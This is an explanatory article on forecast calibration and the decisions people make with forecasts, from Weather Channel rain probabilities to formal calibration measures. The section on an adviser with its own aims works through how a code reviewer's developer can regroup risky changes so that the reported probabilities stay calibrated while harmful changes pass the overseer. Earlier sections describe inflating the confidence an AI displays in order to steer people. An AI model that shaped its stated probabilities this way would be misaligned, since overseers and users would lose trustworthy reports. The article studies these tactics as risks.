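*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares 169,163 of the Channel's rain probabilities with the weather that followed. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006, for the same day and up to nine days ahead. They chose one city in each state, then dropped eight whose nearest weather station was too far away or at too different an elevation, leaving 42 locations.

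The Channel's near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not at the low end. When it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, while it rained on 18.0% of those days. The 20% forecasts, which made up 4,930 of the 17,338 same-day forecasts, account for 4.1 points of that 5.2-point gap.

Whether this matters to a user depends on their cost-loss ratio (C/L). The table is for a user who treats the stated 0.2 as the true probability.

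| C/L | Action at a stated 0.2 | Better action at the true 5.5% | Average loss from the error, per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | protect | protect | none |
| 0.1 | protect | don't protect | 0.045 L |
| 0.2 | either | don't protect | 0.145 L if the user protects |
| 0.5 | don't protect | don't protect | none |

The lean harms users with a C/L between 0.055 and 0.2, and those near the top of that range lose most. The user with a C/L of 0.05 is just below the range and is not harmed. With a base rate of 18% and a C/L of 0.2, perfect forecasts would save a user 0.144 L per day compared with never protecting. Protecting whenever the stated probability is 0.2 wastes an average of 0.041 L per day, more than a quarter of that saving.

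Users with a C/L of 0.5 have a different problem, because the Channel avoided stating 0.5. Eight days ahead, it stated 0.6 in 4,082 forecasts and 0.5 in only 95. Nine days ahead, it stated 0.6 in 2,306 forecasts, but rain followed no more than 32% of the time at any stated probability. A user with a C/L of 0.5 who protected on those forecasts therefore wasted at least 0.18 L on average.

Bickel and Kim suspect that the bias at low probabilities came from the forecasters' software. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering a probability of rain. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all of these probabilities as nearly equivalent.

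*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the Channel avoided 0.5 as a matter of policy because it believed people would read it as an admission of ignorance. But rain fell in only about 22% of the forecast periods, so users would have learned from a 0.5 forecast that rain was more than twice as likely as usual.

The 2011 study covered almost 13 million forecasts for 734 US stations, from November 2008 to October 2010. It compared the Channel with the government's National Weather Service and the company CustomWeather. For forecasts one day ahead, the Weather Service had a Brier skill score of 0.47 in the cool half of the year and 0.36 in the warm half, compared with 0.42 and 0.33 for the Channel. The two organisations' forecast periods did not match exactly in the western states, but the Weather Service also did better in the Northeast,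 where the periods did match.

By then the Channel no longer consistently overstated the chance of rain. Its average forecast was 3.2 percentage points too high one day ahead in the cool season and 0.6 points too high in the warm season, but it was too low three to seven days ahead. The Weather Service's forecasts were too low on average in both seasons. Part of that may come from the study's method, because the service seldom displayed a 10% chance and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing probability as zero.

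Some of the Channel's probabilities were still far off. When it gave a 70% chance of rain in the warm season, rain fell 84% of the time. Bickel and colleagues remark that someone planning a picnic may not care about this difference, but a utility company might. In the cost-loss model, the difference matters only to users with a C/L between 0.7 and 0.84, who don't protect themselves when they should.

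### Who should weigh the stakes

One defence of overstating the chance of rain is that a miss hurts more than a false alarm. Suppose that users protect themselves only when the stated probability reaches 50%, whatever their stakes. If their C/L is 0.1, they ignore every risk between 10% and 50%, although they should act on all of them. A forecaster who knows their C/L can correct for this by stating

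stated odds = true odds × (L − C)/C.

The multiplier here is 9, so when the true chance is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the forecaster states odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Users then take precautions at the right point without weighing costs and losses.

But the same shift misleads a user who does think about the stakes. This user also has a C/L of 0.1 and protects when the stated probability is above 10%. With the shift, stated odds of 1 to 9 mean true odds of 1 to 81, so the user protects against any risk above 1.2%. The stakes are counted twice, in the forecaster's shift and in the user's threshold. When the true risk is 5%, the user spends 0.1 L to avoid an expected loss of 0.05 L.

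The shift is also wrong for anyone with different stakes. A user whose protection costs half the potential loss (a C/L of 0.5) and who acts at a stated risk of 50% will buy that protection when the true risk is 10%.

The stakes should therefore be counted only once, preferably in the threshold for acting. Users who know their own C/L need the adviser's best estimate of the probability. For users who don't want to do the calculation, an adviser who knows their stakes can issue a warning whenever the probability is above C/L and publish the unshifted probability beside it. Inflating the probability is a poor way to warn users because the result looks like an estimate, and they can't undo the inflation unless they know the formula.

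### When false alarms make people stop responding

An adviser who issues warnings has to choose the threshold, and C/L may be the wrong choice if people stop responding. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explore this with Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when the shepherd boy raises the alarm, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is then 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf at any probability above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms might then be false.

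The villagers in the fable wouldn't put up with that. Roulston and Smith therefore add a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. If the chance of a wolf is p, a warning leads to an average cost of

qC + (1 − q)pL.

If q is fixed, the best warning threshold is still C/L. But suppose that q rises with the threshold t, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. In their simplest version q = t, so people always act on warnings that are certain to be right and never act if warnings are constant. If all values of p are equally common, the average cost as a share of L is

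1/2 + tc(1 − t) − t(1 − t²)/2,

where c is C/L. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best threshold:

t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)]/3.

The warning threshold with the lowest average cost is 1/√3, or about 58%, for a very small C/L, and 59% for the villagers. Warning them at 10% would cost 0.46 L on average, because they would ignore nine warnings in ten. Warning them at 59% would cost 0.33 L. If they acted on every warning, the 10% threshold would cost only 0.095 L.

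However, the higher threshold harms a villager who would have acted on every warning. This villager now gets no warning when the risk is between 10% and 59%, and loses 0.21 L on average instead of 0.095 L. Publishing the probability as well as the warning would let this villager act earlier.

Roulston and Smith point out that the UK's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which looks far too high by the ordinary cost-loss rule. The threshold might be justified if false alarms make people less likely to comply, but the more realistic version of their model, in which high probabilities are rare, gives less support for it. With a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.01, raising the threshold to about 30% can more than halve the average cost if high probabilities are fairly common and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. When the event is rare and people are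 very intolerant, the best threshold is high, but choosing it saves less than 5% because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rarely issued.

All of this depends on the assumed link between the threshold and compliance, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. The argument also conflicts with the earlier defence of overstating the chance of rain. An adviser should warn early if misses are harmful but late if false alarms destroy trust, and has to know how users respond before choosing.

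Users can also get less than the full value of a forecast because they have to learn how good it is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) models people who decide from experience whether to use a forecast. Their losses differ most from those of a perfectly informed user when C/L is intermediate.

### Does overstated AI confidence help?

People often give an AI's advice too little weight when combining it with their own judgement. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to compensate by showing people a higher confidence than the AI had.

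Participants answered 32 binary questions in one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm or guessing incomes. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

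In the first round, people moved their marker only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used this data to train one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the marker and another to predict how far. They then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that should lead to the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the AI's original probability, the displayed confidence in its preferred answer is

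1/(1 + e^−(a|A| + b)).

The number a controls how steeply displayed confidence rises, and b sets its minimum. With b = 1, for example, the AI never displays less than 73% confidence. The distortion doesn't change which answer the AI gives or how its answers rank by confidence.

In the main experiment, with 50 US participants per task, people who saw the inflated confidence improved more on nearly all the tasks. It also helped new participants in the UK, whose final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with the original confidence. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

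The likely reason is that the AI was more accurate than the people. It was right on 90% of the paintings, while the original US participants were right on 64% without help, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. A further test with 100 people supports this. Some of them saw the same high confidence on every painting, which removed all information about when the AI was unsure. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in this group, 28.5 in the group shown the fitted distortion, and 19.0 in the group shown the original confidence. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, but the results give no sign that the fitted distortion helped people judge when to trust the AI.

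Accuracy is also a narrow test because it treats both kinds of mistake alike, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a = 1 and b = 1, and the AI estimates a 20% chance of harm. The distortion increases its confidence in the more likely answer, "no harm", so it displays an 8% chance of harm. Someone with a C/L of 0.1 who trusts that number will not protect against a 20% risk. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest fitting the distortion to the consequences of mistakes in high-risk settings, but a user who also applies a threshold would then count those consequences twice. The researchers say that the AI in their experiments could mislead people and that their methods are not suitable for practical use.

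Overstated AI confidence did harm when the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people it advised. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People were right 65% of the time on their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

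Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when average confidence matched accuracy, by 7.2 points when the AI was overconfident and by 6.5 points when it was underconfident. People followed wrong advice more often from the overconfident AI, and rejected right advice more often from the underconfident one. Only 26% noticed the overconfidence and 29% the underconfidence. (Li and colleagues matched only the average, so their "well-calibrated" AI need not have been calibrated at each stated confidence.)

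Telling people about the problem barely helped. In a second experiment, another 126 people learned whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback on ten practice questions. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but the gains were only 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, not significantly better than before. In principle, these people could have corrected the stated confidence by ten points. Instead, they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

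*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. 184 people each solved 20 logic puzzles and could revise their answers after seeing advice from a simulated AI, which labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with "calibrated" advice and by only 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" advice.

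Fregosi and colleagues tested advice from an AI that was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, which they call "miscalibrated." They present their study as a warning against deliberate distortion, but Vodrahalli and colleagues' distortion kept the order of confidence intact, whereas this AI was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The study does show that confidence can do a lot of harm when it is highest on the wrong answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because the calibrated and miscalibrated advice came with different puzzles in a fixed order.

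Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, shift probabilities for another reason. According to prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ means more distortion. Nizri and colleagues first calibrate the AI's probabilities and then apply an approximate inverse of this formula. If people treat 90% as if it were 80%, the AI should display 90% when the true chance is 80%.

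They tested this on rain forecasts and loan approvals. Each participant saw one of five versions: the original probabilities, calibrated ones, either of these with the prospect-theory correction, or a control in which the outcomes were random. Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between the AI's predictions and people's actions. Calibration plus the correction gave a significantly higher correlation than any version without it. Participants' stated trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the four versions with real outcomes.

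A higher correlation means that people's actions followed the predictions more closely, but not necessarily that they chose well for their stakes. With γ = 0.61, people weigh a 3% chance roughly as they should weigh 10%, so a corrected display would show a true 10% risk as 3%. This could help someone who acts on a feeling about the number. But a user who compares the number with a C/L of 0.05 would see 3% and not protect against a risk that is actually 10%.

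### An adviser with its own aims

The advisers described so far shifted probabilities to benefit the user, or at least meant no harm. Li and colleagues ask whether developers should be free to do this even with good intentions, since the same methods could steer people towards choices that harm them. One possible safeguard is to let advisers choose any probabilities that keep their calibration error below a set limit.

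*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies what an adviser can do under such a limit. The adviser's own payoff depends on what the user does. The user takes each stated probability at face value and chooses the best action for it. The adviser may turn its information into probabilities in any way that keeps the ECE within the limit.

They prove that, when the adviser's payoff depends only on the stated probability and the action it leads to, the adviser does best by understating low probabilities, overstating high ones and staying calibrated in between. The adviser can also find its best strategy efficiently. If the limit on calibration error is zero, the problem becomes Bayesian persuasion, a standard problem in economics, and the adviser can still influence the user by choosing which cases to group together.

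Reviewer C gave 600 of the software changes a 0.005 probability of being harmful, 300 a probability of 0.08 and 100 a probability of 0.5. Its advice cut the overseer's loss from 1,000 to 550. If the reviewer's developer wants as many changes as possible to pass, it can group 150 of the 0.08 changes with the 600 safest ones and state 0.02 for all 750. On average, 15 of these are harmful, which is 2%, so the reviewer is still perfectly calibrated after this regrouping.

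The overseer holds only changes above 0.02, so all 750 pass. The harmful ones cause a loss of 750, and holding the other 250 changes adds 250, for a total loss of 1,000. The advice no longer has any value to the overseer, even though it has no calibration error.

With an ECE limit of 0.01, the developer can still make the overseer worse off than with no advice. The developer can state 0.02 for all 900 changes in the two safer groups, where the true frequency is 0.03, and give accurate figures for the other 100. The ECE is then 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is within the limit. The overseer passes all 900 changes and loses 1,450, the same as with reviewer A, whose ECE was twice as high.

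Feng and Tang note that a limit on calibration error protects a user who trusts the numbers, because the user's regret (the extra loss compared with making the best use of the same advice) can't exceed that error when the stakes are on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overseer loses 50 for each harmful change that passes, so an ECE of 0.009 allows a regret of up to 0.45 per change, or 450 over the 1,000 changes.

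## One forecast for many users whose stakes are unknown

An adviser with many users seldom knows how much any of them stands to lose. The same rain forecast reaches a picnicker, a builder and a reservoir operator, and one company may sell the same AI model to hospitals with different treatments and costs. Theorists have therefore looked for calibration measures that limit every user's loss, whatever their stakes.

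One small example can be used to compare most of these measures. A predictor gives a 0.4 chance of rain on half of all days and a 0.6 chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the 0.4 days and on 80% of the 0.6 days. Each forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use this predictor to show that ECE can overstate the harm from miscalibration.

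The table gives the average daily cost to three users who each lose 1 if it rains and they haven't protected themselves.

| Threshold (C/L) | Trusting the forecasts | Acting on the true frequencies | Acting on a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 (always protects) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 (protects at 0.6) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 (never protects) | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing from the miscalibration, because correcting the forecasts from 0.4 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 0.8 would not move either across the threshold. The user at 0.3 pays 0.3 for protection on days with a forecast of 0.4, when the expected damage is only 0.2. That wastes 0.1 on half the days, or an average of 0.05 a day. The user at 0.7 goes unprotected on days with a forecast of 0.6 and loses 0.8 on average instead of paying 0.7, an extra loss that also averages 0.05 a day.

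Users whose thresholds are just below 0.4 or just above 0.6 lose the most, almost 0.1 a day. If thresholds are spread evenly across users, the average loss is only 0.02 a day. The Brier score is based on this kind of average.

### The worst-off user

Many decisions have more than two options, so the general definition uses payoffs. Let U(a, y) be what a user gets from action a when the outcome is y. A user who trusts a forecast p picks the action a*(p) with the highest value of

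p U(a, 1) + (1 − p) U(a, 0).

If the event really happens in a share q of the cases with forecast p, the user should have picked a*(q). The loss from miscalibration for this one decision is therefore the average of

U(a*(q), y) − U(a*(p), y).

The Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such average over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions they offer.

The user who loses most from the 0.4/0.6 predictor is someone with a safe option. Suppose a market trader can stock umbrellas, ice cream, or a mix of both. Umbrellas earn 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one, ice cream earns the reverse, and the mix earns slightly more than 0.6 in any weather. When the forecast is 0.4, the trader expects ice cream to earn 0.6, so the mix looks better. When the forecast is 0.6, the trader expects the same from umbrellas and again chooses the mix. A trader who knew the true frequencies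 would sell ice cream on the 0.4 days and umbrellas on the 0.6 days, and would earn 0.8 a day on average, so the miscalibration loses the trader almost 0.2 a day. No user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 can lose more than 0.2, so the CDL is 0.2.

Hu and Wu show how to find the worst decision efficiently by solving a linear program. They also prove that a search over decisions with only two actions always finds at least half of the CDL.

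Economists and game theorists often use a related quantity, swap regret. Here the user looks back and may replace every use of one action with another, for example "whenever I protected, I should have done nothing". Swap regret is the most that such a rule σ would have gained, the maximum over σ of the average of

U(σ(a), y) − U(a, y).

The user at 0.3 protects every day, so the only possible swap is never to protect, which would cost 0.5 a day instead of 0.3. This user has no swap regret but still loses 0.05 a day, because any swap changes the action on both the 0.4 days and the 0.6 days. This gap between swap regret and loss disappears in the worst case, because some user has a separate action for each forecast, such as a trader with two slightly different mixed stalls. Hu and Wu prove that the largest swap regret over all bounded decisions equals the CDL.

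### From perfect calibration to a bound on the loss

If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, nobody regrets trusting it. To see why, take all the days with forecast v. The event happened on a share v of them, so an action a would have earned an average of

v U(a, 1) + (1 − v) U(a, 0)

on those days. This is exactly the quantity the user maximised when choosing, so no other action would have earned more. The same holds for every forecast v, and therefore for all the days together. The argument doesn't use anything about the payoffs, which is why it covers users the forecaster has never heard of.

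Conversely, the CDL is zero only if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a user has to name a number a and gets a payoff of 1 − (a − y)². A user who trusts the forecast names p, but the best number to name is q, and naming p lowers the average payoff by (p − q)². This user therefore loses from any miscalibration.

The same user gives a lower bound on the CDL, which is at least the average of (p − q)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the CDL is at least ECE².

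For the upper bound, suppose the user trusts p and chooses a, while b would be best at the true frequency q. At p, action a looks at least as good as b. Moving from p to q changes the expected payoff of each action by at most |p − q|, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. So b can beat a by at most 2|p − q| at the true frequency. Averaging over the forecasts gives

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

For the 0.4/0.6 predictor, these limits are 0.04 and 0.4. In the cost-loss model with L = 1, the upper limit is the ECE itself, because protection costs the same whether or not the event happens, so only the value of not protecting depends on the outcome.

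How close the CDL comes to either limit depends on how the errors are distributed across forecasts. If it rains every day and the forecast is always 0.99, all the error is at one forecast. A user with a threshold of 0.995 makes the wrong decision every day, and the CDL is of the same order as the ECE of 0.01. Suppose instead that a predictor uses 100 forecasts equally often, spaced 0.01 apart and each 0.01 too high. The ECE is again 0.01, but any one threshold falls between the forecast and its true frequency for only one of the 100 forecasts. A cost-loss user therefore makes a mistake on 1% of days and loses at most 0.01 each time, which averages to at most 0.0001 per day. Hu and Wu put the CDL in this example between 0.0001 and 0.0008.

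This gap matters for forecasters who have to learn as they go. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose CDL after T days is at most about log T/√T, even if an adversary chooses the weather. No algorithm can reduce ECE that quickly against every adversary.

### Easier promises: the base rate and a list of users

A forecaster could promise less, for example that no user would have done better with the base rate. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, define the U-calibration error as the largest amount that any user with bounded payoffs loses by trusting the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. That constant is the base rate b, so the error is the maximum over decisions of the average of

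U(a*(b), y) − U(a*(p), y).

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee even this. Reviewer A beat the base rate on the Brier score, yet the overseer lost 450 more by acting on A's forecasts than by holding all 1,000 changes. Dividing 450 by the 1,000 changes, and then by the loss of 50 from each harmful change that passes, shows that A's U-calibration error is at least 0.009. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that doing well on any single score can't protect every user, and they give an algorithm that protects them all. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves on it with an algorithm that has much lower regret for users whose losses change smoothly with the forecast.

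But a predictor can have zero U-calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated. In Hu and Wu's example, a predictor forecasts 1/4 whenever the event is not going to happen and 3/4 whenever it is. Users with thresholds between 1/4 and 3/4 make perfect decisions. Those below 1/4 always protect and those above 3/4 never do, just as they would if the forecast were always the base rate of 1/2, so nobody is worse off than with the base rate. However, a user with a threshold of 0.24 pays for unnecessary protection on half the days, at an average cost of 0.12 a day. The 0.4/0.6 predictor has no U-calibration error either, since no user in the table pays more by trusting it than by acting on 0.5.

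Another option is to promise good decisions to particular users. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells a skin-disease model to many clinics. With many possible diagnoses, full calibration means that among all images given the same list of probabilities, each disease occurs at its listed rate. The number of possible lists and the amount of data needed to check them both grow exponentially with the number of diseases.

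Their alternative, decision calibration, starts from a set of loss functions, one for each kind of user. Let δ be a decision rule that is best for some user in the set, and ŷ an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast p. The predictor is decision-calibrated for the set if

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p))]

for every loss function ℓ in the set and every such rule δ with the same options. In words, each user can correctly work out from the forecasts what any of these rules will cost on average. It follows that no user in the set would do better by borrowing another's rule, and that each knows in advance what loss to expect. The company can publish the set, and a clinic can check whether its own losses are in it.

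Zhao and colleagues use this to work out whom older kinds of calibration protect. AI developers often calibrate only the probability of the model's top answer. This protects people who either accept the top answer or say "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, but not a doctor who must weigh the third most likely diagnosis because it is the deadly one. Calibrating each class separately protects people who ask a yes/no question about one class, and only full calibration protects everyone. On skin-lesion photographs and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, recalibrating for all users who choose among a limited number of actions led to better decisions than existing methods.

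The result of the test depends on which users are in the set, and a set with a single user can hide that user's own loss. For the user at 0.3 alone, the 0.4/0.6 predictor is decision-calibrated, because this user always protects, expects to pay 0.3 and does. The user at 0.5 expects to pay 0.45 but pays 0.35, so the predictor fails the test for the one user in the table whom it doesn't harm. If both users are in the set, the test also checks what the first user would pay under the second user's rule of protecting only at 0.6. The forecasts imply 0.35 but the true figure is 0.25, so the predictor fails, which exposes the first user's loss of 0.05.

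### A calibrated predictor that looks bad in every sample

All these definitions use the true frequency behind each forecast, but anyone checking a predictor has only a sample of forecasts and outcomes. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) names two properties a measure should have. A measure is actionable if a low value limits the losses of people who act on the forecasts, and testable if a sample is enough to estimate it. ECE is actionable but in many practical cases not testable.

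*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad the problem is. Suppose a predictor's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the event happens with exactly the stated probability. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, so its true CDL is zero. But in a sample of any size, no two forecasts are exactly the same, so the observed frequency for each one is either 0 or 1.

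The user who names a number a and gets 1 − (a − y)² could, in hindsight, have named each outcome exactly. Every forecast is at least 1/3 from its outcome, so the apparent loss is at least 1/9. On average it is about 0.24, and the sample's ECE is about 0.48. Even a million cases wouldn't improve these figures, because each case brings a new forecast. Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can both limit the loss of every user who trusts the exact forecasts and shrink to zero as samples from a calibrated predictor grow.

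Measures that can be estimated from samples have the opposite weakness. The smooth calibration error gives nearby forecasts nearly the same weight, so their errors can cancel out. Suppose a predictor says 0.51 before every wet day and 0.49 before every dry one, and half the days are wet. Moving each forecast by 0.01 to 0.50 would make the predictor perfectly calibrated, and its smooth calibration error is already below 0.01. But a user with a threshold of 0.52 never protects against rain, and loses 0.24 a day more than someone who knows that 0.51 means certain rain.

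It is debatable whether this user has been harmed, since a constant forecast of 0.5 would have served them no better. But they missed an opportunity, because the second decimal place of the forecast perfectly predicted the weather. CDL counts such missed opportunities in full, which is also why nobody can measure it from a sample. With few cases, a real pattern in the decimals can't be distinguished from luck.

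### Three ways round the problem

Rossellini and colleagues judge calibration over ranges of forecasts instead of single values. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest value, over all intervals I, of

|E[(y − p) × 1{p in I}]|,

where 1{p in I} is 1 if the forecast is in the interval and 0 otherwise. For the 0.4/0.6 predictor, an interval around 0.4 alone gives 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1. An interval that contains both forecasts gives zero because the errors cancel, so the cutoff error is 0.1. The sampling error of this measure shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of cases.

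However, the measure covers only corrections that keep the forecasts in order, and no user can gain more than twice the cutoff error from these. The true frequencies of the 0.4/0.6 predictor are in the same order as its forecasts, so the limit is 0.2, which equals the trader's loss. If a predictor instead uses 100 forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and they are alternately 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high, nearly all the errors in any interval cancel and the cutoff error is only 0.002. But a user with a threshold of 0.5 still loses 0.075 a day compared with acting on the true frequencies. To recover that loss, the user would have to act in opposite ways on neighboring forecasts such as 0.431 and 0.433.

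*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines CDL relative to a chosen set of corrections, as the most any user could gain from a correction in the set. It then shows for which sets CDL can be estimated from a sample. This depends on how freely the corrections can move individual forecasts above or below a threshold. If they can place any number of forecasts above or below it in any pattern, no sample is large enough. Order-preserving corrections can't do this, and neither can corrections that cross each threshold only a fixed number of times.

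Smooth corrections, which never change faster than the forecast itself, fail because they can cross 0.5 any number of times, and each crossing can change a decision. These results give some support to developers' common practice of recalibrating models with isotonic regression, which searches for the best order-preserving correction.

Bairaktari and colleagues take the third approach and change how people use the forecast. Nobody needs to distinguish 0.431 from 0.433, so the user rounds the forecast and then treats the rounded number as true. With this rounding, the guarantee can cover every correction and every decision with bounded payoffs.

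Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. Choose a grid with steps of 1/m.
2. Round each forecast at random to the grid point just above or below it, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. On a grid of quarters, 0.4 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0.25 with probability 0.4.
3. Let πⱼ be the share of cases that end up at j/m, and qⱼ the frequency of the event among them. For each grid point i/m, add up πⱼ(qⱼ − (i + 1)/m) over the points up to i and πⱼ(i/m − qⱼ) over the points above i, leaving out negative terms. SCDLₘ is the largest of these sums.
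4. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and take the smallest value of max(SCDLₘ, 1/m).

The third step finds the threshold at which wrong decisions cause the largest loss, ignoring errors small enough to come from rounding. The fourth balances the information lost on a coarse grid against having too few cases at each point on a fine one. For the 0.4/0.6 predictor, the balance is at m = 16, where SCDL₁₆ is 0.056 and 1/m is 0.0625, so the SCDL is 0.0625. The swap regret of users who round to sixteenths is at most four times this, or 0.25.

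| Measure | Value for the 0.4/0.6 predictor | What it limits | Sampling error for a calibrated predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | 0.2 | loss of anyone who trusts the exact forecast | doesn't shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.02 | no direct limit on losses | about 1/√T |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.1 | gains from order-preserving corrections, within a factor of 2 | about 1/√T |
| ECE in ten bins | 0.2 | regret of anyone who rounds to the bins, within a factor of 2 | about 1/T^(1/3) at best, if the number of bins grows with T |
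| SCDL | 0.0625 | regret of anyone who rounds to the grid, within a factor of 4 | at most about log T/√T |

Binned ECE already protects users who round, so SCDL's advance is in speed. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with this kind of guarantee can beat 1/√T, which leaves little room to improve on SCDL. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another candidate, rankECE, and proves that it is testable and actionable.

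The experiments with SCDL are less decisive than the theory. Bairaktari and colleagues fitted a simple model to 500 artificial cases and estimated each measure from 1,000 more, in four settings that differed in how well they suited the model. SCDL had the smallest standard deviation in three of the four. In one of those three, its standard deviation was 0.006, against 0.015 for binned ECE and 0.016 for the cutoff error. But SCDL also gives smaller numbers. Its average in that setting was 0.036, against 0.117 for binned ECE, so its standard deviation was a larger share of its average (17% against 13%).

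A second experiment compared the measures with the regret of one user, whose threshold was 0.35, across 200 random settings. For the fitted model, SCDL, binned ECE and the cutoff error all closely tracked the user's regret. The researchers then replaced every forecast p with 1 − p, which reversed the order of the forecasts. The cutoff error no longer tracked regret, while SCDL still tracked it moderately well, though less well than binned ECE. This user acted on the exact forecasts, without the rounding that SCDL's guarantee assumes, so the test was hard for SCDL. For an overseer with a known threshold, the test gives no reason to prefer SCDL to binned ECE.

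### Acting cautiously on a partly calibrated forecast

Users can also protect themselves if they know what kind of calibration the predictor has. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, suppose that the user knows the forecasts have passed certain tests but nothing else about the truth. The user considers every set of true frequencies consistent with those results and picks the decision rule whose worst payoff across these sets is highest. The user should trust a fully calibrated forecast, because only one set is then possible, but should ignore a forecast with no calibration and prepare for the worst outcome.

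If forecasts are correct only on average within each bin, the rule is to act on the bin's average and ignore differences inside the bin. The overseer's reviewer stated 0.045 and 0 the wrong way round, in a bin with a correct average of 0.03. If the overseer had acted on 0.03, they would have held all 1,000 changes and lost 1,000 instead of 1,900.

When the differences inside a bin are real, a cautious user does worse than one who trusts the forecasts. The 0.4/0.6 predictor is correct on average over all days. A user with a threshold of 0.5 who knows only this should act as if the probability were 0.5 every day, which leads to a loss of 0.5. Trusting the forecasts would have led to a loss of 0.35.

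Kiyani and colleagues also prove that trusting a decision-calibrated forecast is the best cautious policy, so users need no extra caution. Their proof uses a slightly stricter version of decision calibration, in which the average forecast has to match the outcomes among the cases that lead to each action. The predictor passes this test for the user at 0.3, who still loses 0.05 a day compared with acting on the true frequencies. But this user has no way of knowing that a forecast of 0.4 means a true frequency of 0.2, and in the worst case that fits the test, any other policy could do worse.

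Two experiments tested the cautious policy on different datasets. In one, a manager chose one of three staffing levels from a forecast of bicycle hire. In the other, an investor chose one of three levels of investment from forecasts of Californian house prices. The forecasts came from small neural networks trained to minimise squared error, which should leave the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts, and the cautious policy relied only on this property.

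On ordinary test data, the manager's average payoff was 0.474 when trusting the forecasts and 0.463 when acting cautiously. The researchers then altered the outcomes to hurt the trusting policy as much as the known calibration property allowed. The average payoff was then 0.393 for trusting and 0.412 for caution. Caution therefore lowered the payoff by 0.011 in normal conditions and raised it by 0.019 in the worst case. If these were the only two possibilities, caution would have the higher expected payoff only if the manager thought the worst case at least 37% likely. For the investor, the figure is 45%. Nobody observed these worst cases in practice, so the experiment shows that the protection works as designed but not how often anyone would need it.

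### What a worst-case guarantee leaves out

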